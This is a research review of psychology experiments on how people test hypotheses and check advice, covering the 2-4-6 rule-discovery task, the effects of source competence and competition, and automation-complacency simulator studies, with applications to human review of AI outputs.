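Farris and Revlin (1989), in *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, compared how undergraduates reasoned in the 2-4-6 task, where they had to produce and test hypotheses, and in another task where they only had to assess them. When the students only had to assess a hypothesis, they consistently looked for evidence that would disconfirm it. When they also had to produce the hypothesis, they used what Farris and Revlin call a counterfactual strategy.

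Suppose a student thinks the rule is "even numbers" and tests this by assuming that the rule is "odd numbers" instead. She tries 3-5-7. If it fits, the rule cannot be "even numbers". If it doesn't, she can rule out "odd numbers", and "even numbers" remains plausible. The triple is a negative test of her original idea, but an experimenter who compares it only with "odd numbers" will record a positive test and may conclude that she is looking for confirmation. Studies that classify triples this way may therefore make people look more biased than they are.

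People who are still searching for a rule also have a good reason to collect triples that fit, because these give them material for the next guess. Garavan and colleagues describe a study by Kareev and Halberstadt in which people rated how useful other participants' triples were. In the first experiment, they rated positive tests highest. In the second, people already knew the true rule and so no longer had to find it, and they gave the highest ratings to negative tests that refuted the guess and also fitted the rule.

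Farris and Revlin's result could therefore come from the lighter workload. In Cowley and Byrne's second experiment, neither group had to produce the guess, so workload can't explain the difference in tests. But that difference was not reliable.

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) compared how people judge the same argument when they think it is their own and when they think it is someone else's. Participants first solved reasoning problems and gave an argument for each answer. They then evaluated arguments that supposedly came from other people, but one of these was their own. Among participants who did not notice this, more than half rejected their own argument (56% in one of the two experiments).

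Participants rejected their own arguments more often when the arguments supported a wrong answer than when they supported a right one. They therefore had some ability to recognise their mistakes, which they had not used when they wrote the arguments. A higher rejection rate alone would not show that people were better critics, since they could be rejecting good arguments as well as bad ones.

Discover's article about the study, *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, reports that about half of the participants said afterwards that they had noticed the trick, and that the researchers left them out of the final analysis. These people tended to have done well on the logic problems. Some of the rest may not have paid much attention to the problems or to their own answers, so the 56% may not hold for careful reasoners. The experiment also measured only how people judge an argument, so it doesn't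 show which tests they would run on a proposal that came without one.

### When trying to refute a guess fails

In experiments with the 2-4-6 task, telling people to look for evidence against a proposal led them to try more disconfirmatory triples but did not help them find the rule. Tweney and colleagues published these experiments in 1980, and Garavan and colleagues summarise them.

One reason may be that participants could find out whether a guess was right by announcing it to the experimenter. Wason thought this explanation unlikely, because it is not difficult to refute a guess oneself. In *A Comparison of Disconfirmatory, Confirmatory and Control Strategies on Wason's 2-4-6 Task*, Gorman and Gorman (1984) did not tell participants whether their guesses were right until the experiment was over. Under these conditions, participants instructed to disconfirm their guesses did better than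 the others. Someone who reviews an AI's answer is usually in a similar situation, with nobody to tell them whether it is right.

Garavan and colleagues tested the same advice on a much harder problem. Twenty students, most of them studying science, spent two hours with a computer program that showed 55 shapes. They had to work out what made a moving particle change course, and could fire particles from any point in any direction and watch their paths. The answer was an invisible circular field around every shape that was not grey. Each field deflected particles that came from outside it but not those that started inside.

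Ten students were told to think of several hypotheses and try to disprove them, and they practised this on the 2-4-6 task. Another ten had ordinary instructions. There were eight rules to find. The students told to disprove their hypotheses made eight correct discoveries in total, while those with ordinary instructions made 27. The ordinary group's overall test scores were also reliably higher.

One student correctly suspected that something surrounded a white rectangle. To try to disprove this, he fired through the rectangle from inside the field, where the field had no effect. After another shot through the rectangle and one through a grey shape, which had no field, he gave up the idea. His results were what the correct explanation predicts, but he took them as evidence against it because he did not yet know enough to choose a diagnostic test. Garavan and colleagues observed several students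 give too much weight to disconfirming evidence. They also thought the instructions may have overloaded the students and led them to aim to disprove hypotheses instead of understanding the problem.

This evidence is limited because there were only 20 students. The instructions also combined two pieces of advice, so either could have caused the harm. The students had to discover the rules, while a reviewer starts with a finished proposal. Still, a reviewer who looks hard for faults in code she doesn't understand could make the same mistake as this student and reject a correct function because of a badly chosen test.

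People do better when the task gives them a specific alternative to think about. In another of Tweney and colleagues' experiments, participants had to find two rules, DAX for ascending numbers and MED for all other triples. Sixty percent got the DAX rule right at their first announcement, although they ran fewer disconfirmatory tests than the people told to disconfirm. They mostly ran positive tests of both rules, and a positive test of one rule is also a negative test of the other.

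*Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) reports a way to get a similar benefit without a second rule. One group of 60 people learned to write down a property of 2-4-6, write down its opposite, and try a triple that had the opposite property. Someone who noticed the numbers were even would try odd ones, and someone who noticed they went up would try a triple that went down. A second group of 60 wrote down properties and tried triples that had them, and a third group of 60 had no training. Everyone had three chances to announce the rule.

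| Training | Found the rule within three attempts |
|---|---|
| Opposites | 78% |
| Properties only | 38% |
| None | 37% |

The opposites group did better mainly at the first announcement. They tried fewer triples before each announcement than people without training, but took longer to find the rule, because writing down properties and opposites takes time.

They also tried descending triples such as 6-4-2 sooner and more often than either of the other groups. A descending triple shows that the order of the numbers matters, which few people consider. It cannot refute the guess "even numbers ascending in twos", because it fits neither that guess nor the true rule. Odd numbers can refute the guess, but the untrained group tried these about as often as the opposites group did. To find the rule, people therefore had to notice the property that mattered as well as refute a wrong guess.

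Branchini and colleagues suggest that the opposites training works partly because people don't have to try to prove themselves wrong. Someone who believes the numbers must be even can try odd numbers, expect a "no", and have to think again when the answer is "yes". This is a confirmatory negative test, the kind that made up 54% of the tests when Poletiek asked people to get their guesses rejected. Poletiek saw those tests as a sign that people could not falsify, but the training results suggest that they can be useful if people vary the right property.

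Part of the benefit may have come from the opposites group's instructions, which explained that a property is irrelevant to the rule if a triple with the opposite property still fits. The properties-only group did not get this explanation, so the two groups differed in what they knew about interpreting an answer as well as in the triples they tried. Branchini and colleagues also caution that they studied only Wason's task, and everyone in it was testing their own guesses.

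The method would be easy to try on other proposals. The doctor might notice that aspirin and amiodarone are both drugs that heart patients take. If she wrote down this shared feature and then its opposite, she would look next at medicines unrelated to the heart, including the missing antifungal.

### How much depends on suspicion

In Cowley and Byrne's experiments, knowing the true rule raised the share of disconfirmatory negative tests from 22% to 90%, while attributing the guess to Peter instead of the person testing it raised the share only from 7% to 32%. People who knew the true rule were certain that Peter was wrong and knew where to find a counterexample, so the results don't show whether suspicion alone would make people good critics. An experimenter could test this by giving people a reason to doubt Peter, such as a record of his past mistakes, without telling them the true rule.

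Suspicion of the source may matter less when a proposal comes with an argument. Mercier and Sperber (2019) predict that a speaker's status affects how much effort people put into understanding an argument, but not what they conclude from it once they have made the effort. Their example is a mathematical proof, which should convince a competent audience just as well if it comes from a scoundrel. In an experiment they describe, whether a source was highly trusted or highly distrusted did not seem to affect how people evaluated equally strong arguments. In Collins and colleagues' scenarios, by contrast, sources made claims without arguments, and people believed the reliable sources more. A reader who can follow an argument can judge it as well as its source, but the doctor can't do this if the AI gives her only a list of drugs.

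There is fairly good evidence that people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own, at least among participants who did not notice Trouche and colleagues' trick. There is much less evidence that they choose better tests for other people's proposals than for their own. Suspicion is not the only cause of strictness towards others. In Cowley and Byrne's second experiment, people abandoned Peter's guess more often than their own, although nothing in the experiment gave them a reason to distrust him.

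An AI's answer is someone else's proposal, so a reviewer may judge it more strictly than she would judge her own work. This advantage could disappear if she spends an hour prompting the AI and editing its code, and comes to think of the result as hers. She also seldom knows in advance that the answer is wrong, so her position is closest to that of the people who tested Peter's guess without knowing the true rule. In the second experiment, 38% of them endorsed his guess even though it was wrong. They had no reason to think Peter was better at the task than they were, whereas many people who review an AI's work believe it is more capable than they are.

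## Experiments that vary the competence and status of the source

Cowley and Byrne told participants nothing about Peter except his guess. Other researchers have told participants how many people support a proposal, or how capable its author is, and recorded whether this changes the tests participants choose. Much of this work comes from the social psychologists Fabrizio Butera and Gabriel Mugny and their colleagues, who began publishing it in 1991. Butera, Sommet and Toma (2018) review it in *Confirmation as coping with competition* and argue that people look for confirmation especially when comparing themselves with someone else threatens their sense of competence.

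### What participants do, and what counts as confirmation

The basic experiment is a short version of the 2-4-6 task. Once the participant has seen the triple 2-4-6, there are three steps:

1. She reads a hypothesis about the rule and a triple that tests it, both supposedly from earlier participants.
2. She writes down her own hypothesis, which can be the same as theirs or different.
3. She writes down a new triple to test her own hypothesis.

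The researchers vary what each participant reads about the source. Each participant writes down a hypothesis, and the researchers count every positive test of it as confirmation and every negative test as disconfirmation, regardless of which answer the participant expects.

The coding can mislead when a participant's hypothesis differs from the source's. Suppose the source proposes "even numbers going up in twos", and she writes "numbers going up in twos" and tries 3-5-7. The triple fits her own hypothesis, so the experiment records her as seeking confirmation. But it doesn't fit the source's, so a "yes" would prove the source wrong, which makes the triple a good way to decide between the two. These scores therefore show how people test their own answers, and show how they test the source's answer only when they have adopted it.

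### Majorities and minorities

In three of the experiments, the answer came from either a majority or a minority of earlier participants. The researchers tested 93, 156 and 155 Swiss university or high-school students and gave each student two problems. In all three experiments, more students used confirmation after reading a majority's answer than after reading a minority's, and the differences were statistically significant.

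*Majority and minority influence in inductive reasoning* (Legrenzi, Butera and colleagues, 1991) reports an experiment with 93 students. The researchers concluded that a majority leads people to think along the same lines as the source, while a minority leads them to think more widely. They also found that the majority's effect was more than simple compliance.

The experiment with 155 people, *Majority and minority influence, task representation and inductive reasoning* (1996), also varied whether participants read that the problem had a single correct answer or several possible answers. When a majority had proposed the hypothesis and participants had read that there was a single correct answer, most adopted the hypothesis and tested it with a triple that fitted it. When a minority had proposed it and participants had read that several answers were possible, most came up with a different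 hypothesis.

Butera and colleagues consider a majority the more threatening source. People tend to assume that majorities are right, so someone who disagrees with one has reason to fear being wrong. But if most earlier participants arrived at the same rule independently, their agreement is also evidence that the rule has merit, and a participant could adopt it for that reason without feeling threatened.

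This explanation fits her choice of test less well. She has to write down a triple whatever she thinks of the source. The majority's support gives her a reason to expect the rule to pass, but no reason to prefer a triple that the rule would pass even if it were too narrow. She may find a fitting triple easier to think of, and see no need for more effort if the rule is probably right.

Another possible explanation is that participants imitated the source, because they also saw how it had tested its hypothesis. For the 1991 experiment, the review compares only people whose source had used a confirming triple, so they may have copied the majority's method along with its answer.

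### More and less competent partners

The experiments in *Interaction with a high- versus low-competence influence source in inductive reasoning* (Butera, Caverni and Rossi, 2005) make imitation a less likely explanation. Participants solved problems while interacting with a partner. In the first study, those with a low-competence partner learned to use disconfirmation. Those with a highly competent partner used confirmation, even when the partner used disconfirmation.

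If people had simply copied good methods, they would have learned more from the better partner. By analogy, Ruth would be more likely to pick up Daniel's habit of trying leap years if she thought he was a worse programmer than she was.

This study can't show that threat was the reason. People have grounds to doubt what a weak partner tells them, and that doubt alone could make them test it harder. To separate threat from doubt, an experimenter has to vary how threatening the source is while keeping its competence the same.

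In a 2001 experiment by Butera and Mugny, described in the 2018 review, 111 Swiss high-school students each faced someone who disagreed with them and whom the experimenters presented as highly competent. For some students, a better evaluation of the other person meant a worse one for themselves. For the rest, the two evaluations were independent, and fewer students used confirmation. The other person was equally competent in both conditions, so students had the same reason to trust him. Of all the experiments in the review, this one gives the best reason to think that something besides trust affects whether people use confirmation.

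In a second change to the same experiment, half of the participants learned that it can help to combine points of view that seem inconsistent, because reality may be more complex than it looks. This also reduced confirmation. Butera and colleagues explain that disagreeing with a competent person is less threatening if both people may be partly right.

However, participants also learned something about the problem from the lesson. Someone who believes that her hypothesis is only part of the truth has a good reason to look at cases outside it, whether or not she feels threatened. The 1996 experiment has the same difficulty, since people who expect several possible answers have less reason to settle on the majority's answer.

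### Rating oneself against the source

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Conflict between incompetences and influence of a low-expertise source in hypothesis-testing*, Butera and Mugny (1995) tried to measure threat as well as create it. The 69 participants, again high-school students, read an alternative hypothesis from a source with little expertise. Before testing their own hypotheses, they rated themselves and the source on competence, qualification, skill and expertise. Some gave each person a separate rating out of 100. Others had to divide 100 points between the two, so each point they gave the source left one fewer for themselves.

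| How participants gave ratings | Average for oneself | Average for the source | Effect on testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | About 50 | About 44 | More disconfirmation |
| By dividing 100 points | About 71 | About 29 | More confirmation |

The scale alone doesn't explain the lopsided ratings in the second row. If participants had divided the points in proportion to the separate ratings, they would have given themselves about 53 and the source about 47. Butera and colleagues interpret the larger gap as a sign of threat, because other research has found that people who feel threatened like to compare themselves with someone worse off.

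A simpler explanation is that confidence may have led participants to confirm their own hypotheses, without any threat. They knew that the source had little expertise, so 71 to 29 may have been their honest opinion once the scale made them compare. Having just rated themselves more than twice as competent as the source, they had reason to feel confident.

Butera and Mugny describe the people who gave separate ratings as facing a "conflict between incompetences", meaning that they doubted both the source and themselves. This led them to look for disconfirmation. This finding suggests that a reviewer who distrusts an AI may still test its answer badly if she is sure of her own.

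### How threat could lead to confirmation

The competence-threat account starts from the claim that people want to see themselves as competent, and judge this partly by comparing themselves with others. Competition becomes threatening when people expect to fall short of a standard, or even when they are unsure where they stand. Someone who expects to win may enjoy it.

Butera and colleagues describe several ways in which this kind of threat could affect which test a person chooses. Muller and Butera found that people under such threat pay more attention to the central features of a task and less to everything else. When someone is testing a hypothesis, the central features are those the hypothesis mentions, so she may try only cases that have them. Trying to outperform others also takes up working memory, which makes it harder to think of a good counterexample, because she has to keep an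 alternative in mind alongside the hypothesis. Finally, a "yes" is reassuring, so she may prefer a test that she expects to produce one.

A reviewer who would like to find an error may still choose a confirming test because, for reasons of attention or memory, she doesn't think of one that would reveal the error. Or she may want reassurance and so prefer a test that won't cause trouble. The experiments on sources show only that people chose more confirming tests, which is consistent with both explanations.

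The account also covers two reactions to a source. People may defend their own answer against it, as in the 1995 experiment, where participants claimed to be better than the source and then confirmed their own hypotheses. They may instead adopt the source's answer and avoid tests that could lead them to disagree with it. Butera and colleagues see this in the 1996 experiment, where confirmation was most common in the condition in which people most often followed the source's rule.

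These reactions lead reviewers to opposite mistakes. Suppose Ruth has written her own date function and it disagrees with the AI's. If she defends her answer, she will test her version on dates she knows it can handle and may reject a correct function from the AI. If she instead has no version of her own and adopts the AI's, she will run the example from the request, get 30 and approve the faulty code. She seeks confirming evidence in both cases, but she over-relies on the AI only in the second.

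Butera and colleagues suggest that the reaction depends on whether a person can easily agree with the source. In the 1995 experiment, the disagreement was there from the start and hard to escape. In the 1996 experiment, participants could simply accept the majority's rule. Butera and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't settle this and call for a study that would separate the two. Until someone runs that study, the account predicts more confirmation both from people who accept a capable source's answer and from people who reject it, which makes it difficult to refute.

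### Whether competition increases confirmation

If the account is right, people who compete should look for confirmation more than people who cooperate. Toma and Butera tested this in 2009 with a problem about a road accident. They put 90 French psychology students into groups of three and gave each member private information that pointed to a different culprit. For example, one member's information suggested a 53-year-old man who had been drinking, while another member was told that the guilty person was under 30. To rule out the wrong suspects, members had to share what they knew.

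Members of 15 groups competed to be the first to offer the best solution, while members of the other 15 had to agree on a joint answer. The competing groups made fewer statements that ruled out anyone's original suspect. A repeat with 28 groups gave the same result.

Competitors have a reason to keep useful information to themselves, so the discussions may not reveal what people were thinking. In two later experiments, with 80 and 120 students, participants only imagined working with two other police inspectors. Either the whole team or just one inspector would be promoted for solving the case. Each participant rated the importance of six further facts, three that supported her original suspect and three that did not.

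When the imaginary colleagues suspected someone else, competing participants rated the supporting facts higher, while cooperating participants rated the conflicting facts higher. Nobody could gain by hiding anything, so secrecy doesn't explain this result. The effect of competition was smaller when participants didn't know whom their colleagues suspected.

Another 144 students worked in groups of three, and some of them learned that each member had special information. The students also rated their own and each other's competence. Those who competed against people with special information rated those people as less competent and shared less of their own information. When the researchers controlled for the ratings, the combined effect of competition and special information on sharing fell from 0.28 to 0.17 and was no longer significant. This is consistent with threat being part of the cause,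 but the analysis can't rule out that people also rated their rivals lower to justify withholding information from them.

These experiments measure how people share and value existing information, but they don't show which tests people would choose for themselves. Cowley-Cunningham measured that choice and found something different. She asked 32 students at Trinity College Dublin to test "even numbers ascending in twos", which she described to all of them as their own hypothesis. Half also read that an opponent called Peter was testing the same hypothesis. The table shows the percentage of each kind of test.

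| Kind of test | No opponent | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory positive | 75 | 37 |
| Confirmatory negative | 13 | 54 |
| Disconfirmatory positive | 4 | 1 |
| Disconfirmatory negative | 8 | 8 |

Cowley-Cunningham concludes that competition helps people falsify their hypotheses, but the table supports this only for the form of the test. Negative tests rose from 21% without an opponent to 62% with one, although participants expected nearly all of the additional ones to agree with their hypothesis. Tests they expected to agree with it made up 88% of the total without an opponent and 91% with one.

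The result still doesn't show the increase in confirmation that Butera and colleagues predict. Their reasoning experiments count any triple that doesn't fit the hypothesis as disconfirmation. If this result is coded the same way, competition almost tripled disconfirmation. If only tests that people expect to fail are counted, competition made no difference.

In her doctoral thesis, *Hypothesis Testing*, written under the name Cowley, Cowley-Cunningham had explained why an opponent might help. A scientist who believes that all swans are white, and knows that a rival doubts it, has a reason to look for black swans before the rival finds one. She may hope not to find any, but she looks in the same places as someone who does. This fits the pattern in the table, where people tried cases outside their hypothesis and expected to be proved right.

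Having an opponent changed people's final decisions less than it changed their tests. Nine of the 16 people with an opponent abandoned the wrong hypothesis, compared with six of the 16 without one, a difference that was not significant. Cowley-Cunningham suggests that people tended to ignore results that refuted their hypothesis. She compares them to novice chess players, who see how an opponent's replies could help their plans but overlook the replies that would ruin them. Some of the negative tests may also have been uninformative, as descending triples would be.

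At least two explanations could reconcile these results. The first is that Peter was testing the same hypothesis as the participants, so they had no competing answer to beat. In the accident experiments, competition mattered most when colleagues disagreed. The second is that participants had no reason to think Peter was better at the task. If they didn't expect to lose to him, the threat account doesn't predict extra confirmation.

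That last defence seems to conflict with another claim by Butera and colleagues, that merely doubting one's standing can be threatening. They use this claim to explain why people confirm so much in ordinary laboratory tasks, where nobody mentions a competitor. Someone who faces an unknown opponent presumably has such doubts too. Unless researchers measure threat separately, they can call the same opponent threatening when confirmation goes up and harmless when it doesn't. Cowley-Cunningham's experiment had only 16 people in each group, and the rise in negative tests was only just significant (p = 0.038), so it would be useful to repeat it with opponents of different ability.

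### Distrust

A competitor also has a reason to mislead you. If people distrust competitors, and distrust makes them more critical, competition should lead them to look for disconfirming evidence. Butera and colleagues consider this objection because several experiments have linked distrust to disconfirmation in rule-discovery tasks.

In 2014, Mayo, Alfasi and Schwarz published two studies of distrust that was unrelated to the task. One used a questionnaire to measure how distrustful people were in general, and the other showed participants an untrustworthy face to evoke distrust. In 2015, Lee, Kim and Schwarz evoked distrust with a fishy smell, since "fishy" can mean suspicious in English. In each case, greater distrust was associated with more use of disconfirming strategies.

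Butera and colleagues reply that participants would not compare themselves with any of these sources of distrust. The face and the smell might make participants suspicious, but could not make them feel less competent. This distinction is reasonable, and it predicts that people should test more critically when they distrust someone who is not a rival, and look for confirmation when the person they distrust might outperform them. Neither set of studies tested this directly, which would require varying both the honesty and the competence of the same source.

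Cowley and Byrne left open whether suspicion alone makes people better critics. The distrust studies suggest that people can become more critical without any evidence that a particular hypothesis is wrong. In the questionnaire study, though, the distrustful people may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their choice of tests. The face and the smell were unrelated to whether a hypothesis was right, so suspicion of this kind would also lead a reviewer to put extra effort into checking correct outputs.

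### Status and the rules of conversation

A source can have high status without being more competent at the task. In 2015 experiments that the review describes, Sommet, Darnon and Butera varied status using students' year of study. They recruited 139 Swiss university students online and gave each one a text about memory. The text explained either that people remember the first items in a list better than later ones or that they remember the last items better. Each student then received a message from a supposed fellow student, in either the same year or a higher one, who argued for the opposite effect.

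Students who cared more about outperforming others said they tried harder to prove themselves right, but only when the other student was in a higher year. The effect was small. In a second experiment, with 73 French vocational students, participants whom the researchers had encouraged to try to outperform others also favoured their own theory more strongly when the other student was more advanced. Both memory effects are real, so the students did not need to defend one against the other. They still defended their own answers against someone of higher status, whereas most people in the 1996 experiment deferred to the majority's hypothesis.

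High status can also affect the questions people ask. Butera and colleagues describe an experiment by Dardenne and Leyens (1995) in which participants tested a hypothesis about someone's personality. Participants preferred to look for confirming information mostly when the other person had high status and they had good social skills themselves. Dardenne and Leyens interpreted this as tact. Someone with good social skills knows to be careful with an important person, and a question that assumes the hypothesis is right may be less likely to offend.

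If so, seeking confirmation can be a sensible way to treat a person even though it tests a hypothesis poorly. A junior doctor who asks a consultant why he chose a drug may know that it would be more informative to ask whether he considered the interaction with warfarin.

The second study by Butera, Caverni and Rossi also suggests that conversational norms affect whether people seek disconfirmation. The researchers proposed that people look for it when they feel able to depart from norms. When no conversational norm was violated, participants used disconfirmation often with a partner of low competence and seldom with a highly competent one. When a norm was violated, they used disconfirmation often with both.

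The competent partner was still competent after the violation, so neither trust nor threat obviously explains why his effect disappeared. Perhaps the violation made him seem less able, or perhaps participants had known all along how to look for counterexamples but felt it was not their place to do so with someone more competent than they were. A reviewer who feels this way needs permission to disagree more than reassurance about her own ability.

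### Whether an AI can be a rival

The sources in these experiments were all people, real or imaginary, so it is uncertain whether a capable AI would have the same effect. Butera and colleagues write that the threat comes from comparison with a potential competitor, such as a schoolmate, a colleague or a fellow participant. Ruth doesn't compete with an AI for grades or promotion. If she thinks of it as a tool, its skill at date arithmetic may threaten her no more than a calculator's skill at long division.

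Elsewhere, however, the review defines the standards that people measure themselves against much more broadly, to include a person, a group, a reputation, a ranking or any other clue to how competent one ought to be. It also cites research in which people felt threatened by comparison with someone better who was unlike them or whose level was hard to reach. An AI could fit this description, particularly if Ruth's manager told her it finds more bugs than the staff do, or if she feared it would replace her.

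Research on distrust makes it important to know whether a user sees the AI as a rival. If the threat account is right, distrust should make her look harder for errors when she regards the AI as a tool, but could make her defend her own solution when she regards it as a competitor.

The other explanations don't require a rival. If people follow a majority because its answer is probably right, they should also follow an AI that has a good record. The 1996 experiment suggests that they will be most inclined to do so when a problem has a single correct answer, such as a date. Agreement among several AI systems might have the same effect as a majority, although it is weaker evidence than it looks if the systems make the same mistakes. If people hold back out of tact, they should find it easier to challenge an AI than a senior colleague, but the difference might be smaller the more they treat the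 exchange as a conversation with a person.

An experiment could separate these explanations by having people review the same AI proposal after telling some that the AI is highly capable and others that it is mediocre. Half of each group would also be told that their own score will appear next to the AI's. If competence threat is the cause, this comparison should make reviewers run more positive tests, especially if they believe the AI is capable. If the cause is trust in a reliable source, the comparison should make little difference. The experimenter should also record what reviewers expect each test to show and whether they have an answer of their own, since the earlier experiments are hard to interpret without this information.

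A reviewer can also feel threatened by other people while she checks an AI's work. In two experiments by Hayek and colleagues, with 162 and 96 students in Switzerland, those who expected a grade more strongly preferred information that supported their original answer. If Ruth's company ranked its reviewers, she might do the same, however she feels about the AI. Telling her only that Daniel will review the same function might instead prompt her to try more unusual dates, as the unseen opponent did in Cowley-Cunningham's experiment.

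## Simulator studies that record how operators check automated advice

The rule-discovery experiments required people to write down a test, but someone who reviews automated advice at work can skip testing it. To measure how often this happens, Dietrich Manzey and other psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology put people in charge of a simulated control room and logged every reading each person opened before accepting a diagnosis.

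### The simulated life-support system

AutoCAMS simulates a spacecraft's life-support system, which normally keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and other conditions within limits by itself. Occasionally a part breaks, such as a valve that leaks or sticks open. The operator then has to identify the fault and order the matching repair, which takes 60 seconds. If she orders the wrong repair, the alarm stays red and she has to control the damaged part by hand until she orders the right one.

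An automated aid sounds the alarm and displays a diagnosis. The operator can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent conditions, but each is hidden until she clicks on it, and then appears for only ten seconds. She also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears at unpredictable times.

Each fault has its own symptoms, so the researchers could work out in advance what an operator needs to know to verify each diagnosis. In the version that Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, two readings are enough for the simplest faults, and others need three or four. For the most complex faults, the operator needs two readings and also has to intervene in the system twice, because two different faults would otherwise look the same. Her score for each diagnosis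 is:

checking score = necessary steps taken before ordering a repair / all necessary steps

An operator who opens three of the four necessary readings scores 0.75, and a lower score means more complacency. Opening other readings doesn't raise the score, so unlike a simple count of checks, it reflects whether operators make the necessary ones.

### Training that includes failures

In all of these experiments, the researchers told operators that the aid could fail and warned them to check it. They also tested whether experiencing a failure has more effect than a warning.

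Manzey's group first exposed some operators to wrong diagnoses from an automated aid during training. These operators later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than operators who had only been told that it could fail. But *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports that they did not look at the system more often when the alarm was silent. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants in one such experiment followed a wrong diagnosis.

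Bahner and colleagues then tested the opposite failure, in which the aid misses a fault. They trained 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for not following instructions. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half of the students and reported all ten for the rest, and its diagnoses were always correct. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid missed two faults and misdiagnosed the last fault.

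| | Missed alarms in training | Warning only |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault, with no alarm on | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 18% | 22% |

Students who had experienced missed alarms before the test watched the system more closely and were much better at noticing the first fault that the aid missed. The other students had caught up by the second missed fault, after experiencing just one failure during the test.

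None of this carried over to diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, and 74% of all students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end. The 74% figure is a poor test of the training because both groups had experienced missed alarms by then. The checking scores are a fairer comparison because they come from the first nine faults, before the aid had failed in the test. With only 23 people, though, a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

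Responding this narrowly makes some sense, since a missed alarm is evidence about the alarm and not necessarily about the diagnoses. But it leaves people unprepared for kinds of failure they haven't met. A doctor who once found that an AI had left a drug off its list might start looking for omissions but still accept a wrong entry. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function an aid performs.

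A larger experiment tested how long the effect of a failure lasts. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reported it first, and the 2012 paper reports it again with the same 88 engineering students, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis for the first fault. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that final diagnosis.

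| Correct diagnoses beforehand | No earlier wrong diagnosis | One earlier wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

One early failure by the automated aid cut the proportion of operators who followed its final, wrong diagnosis from 20% to 5%. The number of correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference.

The researchers also compared trust with checking in the two groups that worked longest. Trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to return to its starting level. Students who had met the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings on average, compared with 92.0% for the others. This gap lasted throughout, so a researcher who measured only trust would have wrongly concluded that the effect of the failure was wearing off.

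A gap of five percentage points in checking seems small compared with the fall in errors. Perhaps a few people accounted for most of the unopened readings, or students who had seen the aid fail also paid more attention to the readings they opened.

### Aids that do more of the work

If people check less when an aid does more for them, the most automated aids should produce the most commission errors. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier study that supports this, by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in which pilots dealt with ice on an aircraft. Wrong advice made the pilots' decisions worse, and did more harm when the aid recommended a response as well as identifying where the ice was. Pilots followed the advice even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

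In 2002, Lorenz and colleagues found signs of the opposite using a version of the life-support task. People whose aid would act by itself unless they vetoed it spent more time checking its diagnoses. But the veto period had a fixed length, so they may have checked more because they had nothing else to do until it ended.

Manzey and colleagues removed the waiting period. They divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid, and the other three received the same diagnoses but different amounts of further help. Each aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

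| What the aid did | Average time to order the correct repair | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | 28.3 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Also listed the actions to take | 28.5 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Also carried them out once the operator confirmed | 20.9 seconds | 5 of 14 |

Students with the most automated aid accepted diagnoses faster. For the most complex faults, they also skipped more of the steps needed to check the diagnosis, mainly the interventions. They never had to intervene by hand after ordering a repair, and Manzey and colleagues suggest that they carried this habit of not intervening into their checking. They did not follow the wrong diagnosis more often than the other groups, but with 14 people in each group, the study could have detected only a large difference.

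Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly, compared with 24 of the 42 who had one. The wrong advice therefore misled people who could probably have found the answer by themselves.

The aid was still useful overall. Students without an aid diagnosed about 91% of the faults correctly, while someone who accepted every diagnosis from the aid would have got 18 of the 19 right, or 95%. Students with an aid got about 98% right, better than the aid alone, because they checked its diagnoses. They were right on nearly all of the first 18 faults, and over half of the students caught the aid's error on the last one.

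Over time, the students also opened fewer readings that were useful but unnecessary, while they went on opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. Manzey and colleagues consider this a sensible saving of effort, but it would have looked like growing complacency if they had counted every relevant reading. The 93.5% isn't comparable with the 60% in the missed-alarm experiment, because the 60% is based on all the relevant readings.

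### Opening the right readings and still following the advice

Researchers can also use the logs to see what people did just before accepting a wrong diagnosis. Some had skipped part of the check, but others followed the aid even though they had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.

| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | After an incomplete check | After a complete check |
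|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues, missed alarms | 17 of 23 | About 80% | About 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, three kinds of aid | 18 of 42 | 7 | 11 |
| Manzey and colleagues, earlier failures | 11 of 88 | 6 | 5 |

In the two later experiments, 16 of the 29 people who followed the wrong diagnosis had checked it completely. Checking could still have reduced errors. Suppose that 90 of 100 operators check everything and 10% of them follow wrong advice, while the other ten skip readings and 60% of them follow it. Nine of the 15 errors then come from people who checked everything, although they were a sixth as likely to make one.

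The amount of checking predicted errors better in some experiments than in others. In the missed-alarm experiment, students who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, while those who followed it had opened 49%. In the comparison of three aids, students who caught the error had not opened significantly more of the necessary readings than those who missed it. Nearly all the students in that experiment opened nearly all the readings, so skipped readings could explain fewer of the errors.

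Students who caught the aid's wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who followed it spent the same time as usual. Noticing the contradiction may have caused the extra time, rather than the other way round, so telling people to look for longer might not help.

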